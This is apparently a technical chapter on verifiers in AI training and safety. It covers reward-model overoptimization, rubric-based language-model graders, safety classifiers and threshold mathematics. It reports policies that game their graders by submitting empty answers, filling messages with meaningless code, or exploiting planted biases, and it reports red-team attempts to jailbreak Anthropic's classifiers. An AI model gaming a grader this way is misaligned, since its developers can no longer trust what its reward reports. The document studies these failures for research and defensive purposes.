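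Developers can also leave the reward model alone and change how training uses it. They commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model being trained and the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect on true reward as stopping training earlier, though they cautioned that other settings might give different results. Dai and colleagues argue against limiting distance from the starting model, because a reward model may be unreliable on some nearby answers and reliable on some distant ones. Their method gives the lowest possible value to words that are practically impossible given the reward model's training data, and leaves other words' values unchanged.

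Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on the sign of the advantage, which determines whether training makes an answer more or less probable. For each answer, they calculate how much the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse the sign:

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

The advantage Aⱼ is the answer's score minus the group average, hⱼ is the answer's list of features, and h̄ is the average list for the group. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε sets the amount of caution. If ε is 0.1, an answer with a Δ of 0.5 keeps 80% of its advantage. For an answer with a Δ of 0.05, the multiplier is −1, which reverses the sign of the advantage and so the direction of training.

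The table shows how often a stronger model preferred the policy's answers to reference answers written by people.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Dai and colleagues' method | Ono and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
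| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

On the instruction-following task, ordinary training left both policies worse than before. Ono and colleagues' method beat ordinary training in five of the six cases, by margins ranging from 1.3 to 39 points. Dai and colleagues' method did best in one case and much worse than ordinary training in two others. The researchers chose each method's settings using the same measure that the table reports, so these results are probably better than a developer without a gold model could expect.

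The sign-based method still needs the divergence penalty. When Ono and colleagues made the penalty ten times weaker in the first case, the true reward collapsed with or without their method. At the normal penalty, their method kept the reward model's accuracy on the policy's answers at around 60%, while accuracy fell towards 50% under ordinary training. The method discounts scores that a small change in the reward model would overturn. If a reward model consistently gives higher scores to a certain style, answers in that style may have a large Δ, and the method would then leave their advantage almost unchanged.

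## Language models as graders

A reward model learns what counts as a good answer from people's choices, so nobody can read the standard it applies. Developers can instead write the standard down and have a language model check each answer against it. For a question with one right result, the standard is usually a reference answer. For medical advice or a scientific explanation, it is often a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for that question. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and the grader credits only the first and third, the answer scores 0.7.

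A program that compares text can't grade free-form answers, because good answers differ in too many ways. The grader has to accept paraphrases, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours", and usually accept points in any order. It also has to credit some points that an answer only implies. For example, an answer that tells a patient to call an ambulance implies that the situation is an emergency.

Designers put some of these allowances in the grader's instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tell their graders to credit a criterion only if the answer meets every part of it, except that the answer need not cover every item in a list introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including". If a criterion asks for ways to save electricity, such as LED bulbs and lower thermostat settings, an answer that mentions only the bulbs passes.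 The limits of this allowance depend on the grader's judgement.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) points out that wrongly crediting an answer with a single criterion can change what a policy learns. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Training should make the first one less likely. If the grader wrongly credits it with a criterion worth 0.3, its score becomes 0.7, the highest in the group, and training reinforces it most.

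### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much of a policy's progress came from undeserved credit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics and instructions, but its verdicts did not affect training.

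On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader disagreed with the panel's majority on 17.1% of medical criteria and 24.2% of science criteria. The strong grader disagreed on 7.9% in both subjects. Most of the disagreements were false acceptances.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions and picked out the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these that the whole panel rejects:

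exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

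Under the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Undeserved credit was therefore accumulating, and the exploitation rate was not rising simply because genuine improvements had run out. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 350 and then fell to 0.36. The exploitation rate rose similarly for two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

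The pattern was the same on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. At that point, the policy trained with the strong grader scored 0.316. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports policies that learned to satisfy the training grader without writing better answers, and Fan and Yoon found that training reward rose while the scores from three stronger graders fell.

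The reference panel can also be wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and scientific experts, the strong training grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the 15–28% may therefore be the panel's mistakes. The weak grader scored only four to six points lower on the same measure, so a small difference on fixed answers became a large one in training. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

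A policy can also learn to fool the stronger model used to measure true quality. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against graders that reason before judging learned to do this. Their answers reached an 89.6% win rate in the creative-writing part of a public benchmark.

Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then calculate how probable those answers are with and without the rubric in view:

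Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it would write if shown it. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so under the weak grader it did not indicate that training should stop.

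### Leniency carried too far

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the mistake. One criterion in their data requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The last column of the table uses invented answers to illustrate each kind of mistake on this criterion.

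| Mistake | Share | Allowance it overextends | Answer that should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | A list of examples need not be complete | Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass (no mention of dilution) |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Readers can draw obvious conclusions | A slightly low blood count is normal in pregnancy |
| Accepting a related claim for the exact one | 29.4% | A paraphrase can replace the original words | Blood volume rises in pregnancy |

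In each case, the grader applies a reasonable allowance to an answer that does not qualify for it. The most common specific mistake, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting an answer that made only one of the two points a criterion required. The second most common, at 21.1%, was giving an answer credit just for being on the right topic.

The weak grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same under both. This suggests that the mistakes come from the difficulty of applying a rubric rather than from the weak grader's own quirks. It also raises the possibility that graders on a panel would make these mistakes together.

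The mix of categories hardly changed during training either. Unlike the models that learned to write "python", these policies seem to have become better at writing answers that almost met many kinds of criteria. But the categories are broad, and a language model assigned them, so they may hide differences between the graders.

Fan and Yoon tested whether a grader's credit depends on the answer containing what the rubric requires. In one example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent. The rubric required the answer to include a question about where the patient lives. The answer noted only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gave it credit.

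In one experiment, GPT-5.5 took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and deleted everything that met a chosen criterion, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. In a control, general remarks were deleted and the required content was left in, and the figures were 93.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 95.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Deleting the required content therefore lowered these rates by only 11 and 25 percentage points more than deleting general remarks did.

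### When the rubric is at fault

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) distinguishes rubrics that omit an important criterion, so that an answer loses no points for violating it, from rubrics that state a criterion too loosely. If the criterion in the stent example read "considers the patient's location", the remark about regional guidelines would arguably meet it, and the rubric's author would be at fault.

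To separate the two sources of error, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the strong grader. The three frontier models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
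|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

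During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria that required them to include something to meeting 42.5%, with the largest gain in safety disclaimers. They met slightly fewer of the criteria that required them to avoid something, falling from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers also contained more false claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether a more balanced rubric would have prevented the decline.

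The judges without a rubric had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. These instructions probably widened the gap, though they seem reasonable for medical advice.

Training with the strong grader instead of the weak one cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in both subjects, but did not eliminate it. A better grader cannot penalize faults that the rubric leaves out. The quality of the rubric also matters. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without them.

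### Answers with no content

Some graders accept responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which single symbols and stock opening phrases replaced the answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These are older models, and the rates depend heavily on the exact input.

An ordinary test would miss this weakness, because people and untrained models rarely submit empty answers. A policy in training can stumble on an empty answer by chance, and empty answers are far easier to produce than correct solutions. In one experiment in the survey, a stock opening phrase grew to 94.26% of a policy's outputs. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty answers, which became fixed within about 170 steps.

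Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to better compare mathematics answers with the answer key. On answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 steps of training a policy against this grader, the grader's reward rose sharply while the true reward, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text.

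This did not happen with the original grader, which had not been fine-tuned, although it too accepted nearly empty answers 23.6% of the time in a separate test. The researchers suspect their policy was too weak to exploit the flaw. A training run without exploitation is therefore poor evidence that a grader is safe to use with a stronger policy.

Larger graders were usually harder to fool in that test. One exception was a mathematics-specialized version of Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 18.9% of the nearly empty answers, while Qwen2.5-72B itself accepted 0.4%. *Discriminative* graders, which give a verdict directly, were more resistant than *generative* graders, which write out their reasoning first. Two discriminative graders accepted at most 0.2% of the nearly empty answers. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against the larger of the two, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of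 the true reward.

One proposed explanation is that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. This is plausible, but the graders also differed in their training data, and only one discriminative grader was tried in reinforcement learning.

### Biases that take longer to find

Subtler biases can take much longer to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added one of four known biases to a grader, giving a bonus of 0.5 for certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format. For each bias, they trained one 4-billion-parameter policy on medical tasks and another on instruction-following tasks. Six of the eight policies exploited the bias, starting between step 68 and step 478.

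To explain the timing, the researchers compared the odds of the feature appearing in successful and unsuccessful answers over the first 60 steps. If 30% of successful answers and 20% of unsuccessful ones contain it, the *odds ratio* is (0.3/0.7)/(0.2/0.8), or about 1.7. Exploitation began by step 116 in the three runs with ratios above 0.9, and at step 301 or later in the three with lower ratios. This fits the earlier experiments with trigger phrases, in which phrases that accompanied correct working became more common as correct working did.

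On the medical tasks, exploitation started late but still did damage. The policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for a policy trained without the bonus. The researchers suspect that the other two runs showed no exploitation because the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in the time available.

### Rules compared with generative graders

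Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, and generative graders mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A rule-based checker rejects any answer it can't match to the key, whereas a generative grader has to interpret whatever it receives, including text its designers never anticipated.

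The pattern has exceptions. One reward model in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker can also accept wrong answers if it checks the wrong thing. On one set of logic puzzles, the checker looked only at the labels a model predicted. One trained model learned to list labels instead of working out the underlying rule, and did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject depends on what it tests and who built it.

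Replacing a strict rule with a language model can hurt training even if the model makes fewer errors overall, because the most damaging errors are false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger.

Huang and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both rules and language models by using a language model to recheck only the answers that the rule rejected. With an off-the-shelf model, this raised the policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. But an answer passes if either checker accepts it, so the combination keeps the language model's false acceptances. The fine-tuned grader that wrongly accepted single symbols was the second checker in such a combination.

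The alternative is to require both to accept. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta that gives AI agents everyday tasks on a simulated phone, does this. Its verifier compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference solution. Identifiers, such as the ID of the email the agent is replying to, must match exactly, and a language model judges whether free text, such as the body of the email, is equivalent.

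The verifier also allows for legitimate differences in method. It ignores how the agent looked for information. If two actions both depend on a third, the agent must do the third first, but it may do the other two in either order if neither depends on the other. A timed action may be up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

On 450 human-labelled attempts, 99% of those the verifier accepted were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct ones. When the same language model judged whole attempts alone, with all the criteria in its instructions, only 53% of those it accepted were correct. Exact checks thus removed nearly all the excess leniency on ordinary attempts.

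They gave less protection when Froger and colleagues trained an agent against an early version of the verifier. In search tasks, the verifier checks only the agent's final message, so the verdict depends largely on the language model. The agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complicated code that contained no meaningful information, and the language model accepted it. Adding a general check on message style stopped the exploit, and the researchers report no further reward hacking in follow-up experiments.

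## Safety classifiers

AI companies also use verifiers called safety classifiers to stop deployed models from giving people dangerous help, such as instructions for a chemical weapon. An input classifier scores the user's request. An output classifier scores the answer as the main model writes it, and stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold.

Benign variation here covers everything that harmless people ask, including a toxicologist's questions about poisons.

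### The refusal budget

Suppose a service receives ten million harmless requests a day. With a false rejection rate of 0.1%, it blocks 10,000 of them. If it also receives 100 harmful requests and blocks 95, more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

Developers therefore set the threshold, and with it the acceptance margin, based partly on how many such blocks they think users will tolerate. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 5, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier blocks anything above the threshold. If users will tolerate 10,000 blocks a day, the threshold is 3.09 and the classifier misses 2.8% of harmful requests. If they will tolerate only 1,000, the threshold rises to 3.72 and the classifier misses 10%.

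In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers tried many pairs of thresholds for an input and an output classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within three limits. The classifiers could block at most 5% of single-message requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point in longer WildChat conversations, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

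### Constitutional Classifiers

The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of forbidden topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining school chemistry. A language model that hasn't had the refusal training usually given to such models writes requests and answers for each topic. Software then paraphrases and translates them and applies known attack techniques, so that the classifiers learn to recognize the same content in many forms. The researchers add ordinary conversations written by contractors and train the classifiers, which are also language models, on the whole collection.

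The output classifier judges an answer before it is complete by estimating, after each token, the probability that the full answer will be harmful. In one test, the system blocked 96.7% of attacks, but in 1.17% of all attempts it cut off the answer only after harmful information had appeared.

The researchers first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to find a *universal jailbreak*, a strategy that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. They could earn up to $15,000 by getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if a language-model grader found at least half as much relevant detail in it as in an unguarded model's answer.

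The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six questions by this standard, but none answered all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five.

We can infer little from this result about a classifier that a company could deploy, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

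Some participants also exploited the grader, as policies do in training. They obtained very long answers, which earned points by covering a lot of ground but were often less useful than their scores suggested. The researchers concluded that their grading was weaker than the classifiers.

They then built a cheaper version with a much lower refusal rate, which covered only chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of a set of generated attacks, including some that used techniques absent from its training, compared with 14% for the main model alone. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic described it as not statistically significant when announcing the system.

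The refusal rate also depends on how many subjects the constitution covers. When the researchers applied the improved methods to the prototype's broader constitution, the false rejection rate was about 1.74%. The 405 participants attacked neither improved version, so the evidence for them comes from automated tests and from attacks people had made on the prototype.

### An uneven cost

Classifiers block harmless requests from some users more often than an average over all traffic shows. The chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 1.5% of the harmless chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level set. In chemistry conversations from WildChat, the main model refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

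If 10,000 of the ten million daily requests resembled the GPQA questions, the classifiers would block about 2,600 of them. This would raise the overall block rate by less than 0.03 percentage points, so a company that watched only that rate could easily miss the increase.

When the researchers adjusted classifiers of different sizes to catch the same share of attacks, the larger ones generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions. They infer that the errors come mainly from the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry, which should improve. But a larger classifier costs more to run, and it must run on every request, including the vast majority that have nothing to do with chemistry.

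### Errors near the boundary

These figures suggest that false rejections cluster where harmless requests most resemble harmful ones. False acceptances seem to cluster there too, since participants more often extracted answers from the prototype with half the detail of an unguarded answer than with all of it. This evidence is indirect, because graded detail only roughly measures how close an answer is to the boundary.

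The researchers' results with training data support the same conclusion. Adding generated examples of permitted topics made the classifiers more than 40% better at catching attacks. Because the classifiers were better at recognizing harmless requests, they could catch more harmful ones within the same limit on refusals. But permitted examples that were too close to the forbidden topics made the training data noisier, so the researchers left them out of the improved version.

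Some errors occur because the threshold is wrong for a certain kind of request. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that harmful requests in English average 5 and harmless ones 0, with a threshold of 3. If harmful requests in another language average only 3, the classifier misses half of them. Lowering the threshold for that language to 1.5 reduces the missed share to 6.7%, but also blocks 6.7% of harmless requests. In English, a threshold of 2.5 would make both error rates 0.62%. Moving the threshold can't reduce both error rates to that level in the other language, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap more.

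Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found a similar pattern in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These models had no separate classifier and decided for themselves whether to refuse. On average, they refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that are common on the web but only 43.9% in rare ones. To find out why, the researchers calculated a harmfulness score from each model's internal activations:

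s(x) = h(x) · v

Here h(x) is the list of activations for request x, and v is the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one in the common languages. The score still separated harmful from harmless requests well in the rare languages, but harmful requests scored lower than in the common languages. Choosing a new threshold from one or two examples of each kind often improved accuracy.

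Aziz and colleagues then used a recalibrated classifier to strengthen or weaken the models' tendency to refuse. In the rare languages, the models had refused harmful requests about 34 percentage points more often than harmless ones. With 32 examples of each kind for calibration, the difference rose to 54.5 points. Many errors remained, because the classifier misjudged some requests and the models answered some harmful ones even when the researchers pushed them towards refusing. Production classifiers are larger and have specialized training, so recalibration may fix a quite different share of their errors.

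### The 2026 system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic's researchers reduced the compute needed to run a large classifier. They first replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then added a first-stage classifier that uses less compute, checks all traffic, and passes only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but does not block the user, so this stage can flag many more conversations than the refusal budget would otherwise allow.

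In the final system, the first stage is a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's activations and requires almost no extra computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations on for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, ten million requests would lead to 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals.

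The probe produces a score at every token, so a single freak value could stop a harmless answer. To prevent this, the researchers train it on the average over the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

The probe averages its scores over M tokens, with M set to 16. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is −3.25 and the probe treats the passage as harmless. Training also gives most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. A harmful and a harmless conversation can begin with the same harmless paragraph. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to give that paragraph a 50% probability of harm.

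According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks for sensitive topics, such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for attacks.

The table compares the four designs Anthropic tested. A serious failure is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Serious failures | Attempts | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
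|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, as in 2025 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in compute is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% of what the main model uses.

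The fall in refusals is harder to judge. Anthropic reports a fall of 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the fall is only about a third, and two of the other designs refused even less. These percentages also count every refusal in ordinary traffic. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the false rejection rate could be lower.

The final system is probably more robust than the 2025 design, but this is not certain. If both were equally easy to defeat, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious failures, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The failure rate per attempt also depends on who is attacking. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack on the third design that answered all eight questions in nearly full detail, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and substantial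 effort. The researchers report no universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing.

### People as searchers

A person attacking a safety classifier usually learns more slowly than a policy in training. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the model submitted 128,000 answers in one training run, and the algorithm used the verdicts to adjust it at every step. The test of Anthropic's final system produced 198,000 attempts, but people had to interpret each result and decide what to try next. Participants in the 2025 programme also learned which of their answers had met the grader's standard, whereas a real attacker without expertise would struggle to judge whether an answer was good enough.

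A policy earns a reward for every wrong answer that passes, whereas someone trying to make a weapon may need a long series of correct answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* illustrates this with a simple model. A person completes each step of a process with a probability of 95% given a fully detailed answer and 50% given a half-detailed one. Based on the most successful participant, the researchers assume that an attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise. The chance of completing a step is then

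0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing ten steps is about 7%, compared with 60% for someone using an unguarded model. This assumes that the steps are independent and nobody can repeat a failed one. Real attackers can retry, so the protection is probably weaker than this.

The provider can also close an attacker's account, which has no equivalent in training. Closing accounts after a single block would mostly punish harmless users, given the base rates. Waiting for three blocks would help with typical users. At a false rejection rate of 0.1%, only about 0.015% of people who send 100 harmless requests would have three or more blocked, if the errors were independent. But a chemist whose questions resemble those in GPQA would have about 26 of 100 blocked. The provider therefore needs to look at what a user has been asking, because the number of blocks would not distinguish a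 chemist from an attacker.

People whose accounts are closed keep what they have learned, and one person can pass a universal jailbreak on to many others. Like a limit on login attempts, closing accounts restricts each searcher but does not shrink the acceptance region.

### Holding back a model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He announced this in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which argues that AI developers need to slow down to get through the current stage safely. Anthropic wants time to improve testing and security so that people cannot easily misuse the models, according to AppleInsider's *Anthropic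 pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026).

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

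A classifier can become inadequate even if its error rates stay the same. If a new model can give more dangerous help than the last one, each harmful request that gets through can do more harm. The developer can then block more harmless requests, accept the greater risk, or delay the release while it improves the classifier. A delay avoids both kinds of error while it lasts, but it also withholds the model from harmless users whose requests the classifier would have allowed.

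## Does tightening the verifier help?

A developer can tighten a verifier by making its threshold stricter or by building a better classifier. A stricter threshold leaves the scores unchanged but requires a better score to pass, so the verifier rejects more good inputs from honest users along with more bad ones. A better classifier changes the scores so that the acceptance region follows legitimate variation more closely. The verifier can then reject more bad inputs without rejecting more good ones.

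### Moving the threshold

In the example with two bell curves, genuine inputs score 5 on average and impostors 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. If each impostor passes with probability p, there is an even chance that at least one passes after N independent tries, where

N = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

| Threshold | False acceptance rate | Tries for an even chance | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
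| 3 | 0.135% | about 510 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.0032% | about 21,900 | 15.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | about 2.4 million | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 makes the search 43 times longer and false rejections seven times as frequent. This may be worthwhile for a login system that limits attempts, because an impostor's chance of getting in within 100 tries falls from 13% to 0.3%.

A model in training makes far more attempts. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a policy submitted 128,000 answers in one run. At a threshold of 4, 128,000 independent impostors would produce about four false acceptances on average, and training would reinforce whatever the accepted inputs have in common.

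The table also assumes that the searcher keeps drawing from the same curve. If the searcher learns to raise the average impostor score from 0 to 1, the false acceptance rate at a threshold of 4 goes back up to 0.135%. This cancels the gain from the stricter threshold, but the verifier still rejects 15.9% of genuine inputs.

### The highest-scoring answers

A stricter threshold can even make the accepted answers worse. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analyse *rejection sampling*, in which a model keeps writing answers to a question until the verifier accepts one. Let c be the share of the model's answers that are right, T the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and F the false acceptance rate. Then

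share of accepted answers that are right = cT / (cT + (1 − c)F)

average number of answers drawn = 1 / (cT + (1 − c)F)

Raising the threshold lowers both T and F, so the result depends on which falls faster. The ROC curve shows this. At its strict end, where T and F are both close to zero, the slope s of the curve is the ratio of T to F. If a very strict verifier accepts 1% of right answers and 0.1% of wrong ones, s is about 10. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as the threshold rises, the share of accepted answers that are right approaches

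cs / (cs + 1 − c)

For a model that is right 20% of the time, this limit is 71% if s is 10 and 96% if s is 100. Drawing more answers can't raise it. The limit reaches 100% only if the slope is infinite or if, at some threshold, the verifier accepts some right answers and no wrong ones. As N grows, best-of-N selection approaches the same limit.

In the bell-curve example the limit is 100%, because very high scores come almost entirely from genuine inputs. A tiny flaw in the verifier changes this. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, and one wrong answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the verifier score it 10.

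| Threshold | Right answers accepted | Average number of draws | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.7% | 5 | 99.4% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 6 | 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.135% | 2,900 | 77% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 11,600 | 7% |

The flaw hardly matters at a threshold of 4, but at 9 almost every answer the verifier accepts contains the phrase. Best-of-N selection has the same problem, even though it uses no threshold. The highest-scoring of 100 answers is wrong less than 1% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 10,000 is wrong about 55% of the time, because a sample that large is more likely than not to include an answer with the phrase.

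Dorner and colleagues prove that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if the ROC curve is concave. Concavity roughly means that a higher score always indicates a better chance of being right, and the phrase breaks this condition.

They also prove that accuracy with many draws cannot be predicted from accuracy with a few. Early gains come from rejecting the lowest-scoring answers, while later gains depend on how well the verifier ranks the highest-scoring ones, and a verifier can be good at one and bad at the other. Whatever the accuracy up to a given number of draws, it could later fall to 0% or rise to 100%. Even if the accuracy curve is concave so far, the gains could stop immediately or continue to 100%. On one school mathematics question, two verifiers gave the same accuracy when the model drew few answers and quite different accuracy when it drew many.

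An ordinary audit is therefore likely to miss the errors that matter most under heavy selection. In the example above, there is a 90% chance that none of the wrong answers in a sample of 1,000 contain the phrase.

The same limit applies to idealized training that only filters out rejected answers, because the best policy then behaves like rejection sampling.

### Narrower tolerances in training

A numerical tolerance sets how far an answer may be from the right one. Egashira and colleagues tested different tolerances by accepting any answer to a sum whose relative error, |answer − truth| / |truth|, was below a set limit. If the right answer is 79.637, a limit of 100% accepts anything between 0 and about 159, and a limit of 10% anything between about 71.7 and 87.6. The table shows how often the trained models were exactly right on new sums.

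| Tolerance in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Within 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |

Narrowing the tolerance tenfold recovered only 2.3 of the 18.7 points the Qwen model had lost, and 3.5 of the 42.7 the OLMo model had lost. The models quickly learned to give answers inside the accepted range, so the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500. After that, almost every answer earned the reward and training had little effect. With a different training algorithm, accuracy declined slightly after about 200 steps, as the model began to write more answers that were close but wrong.

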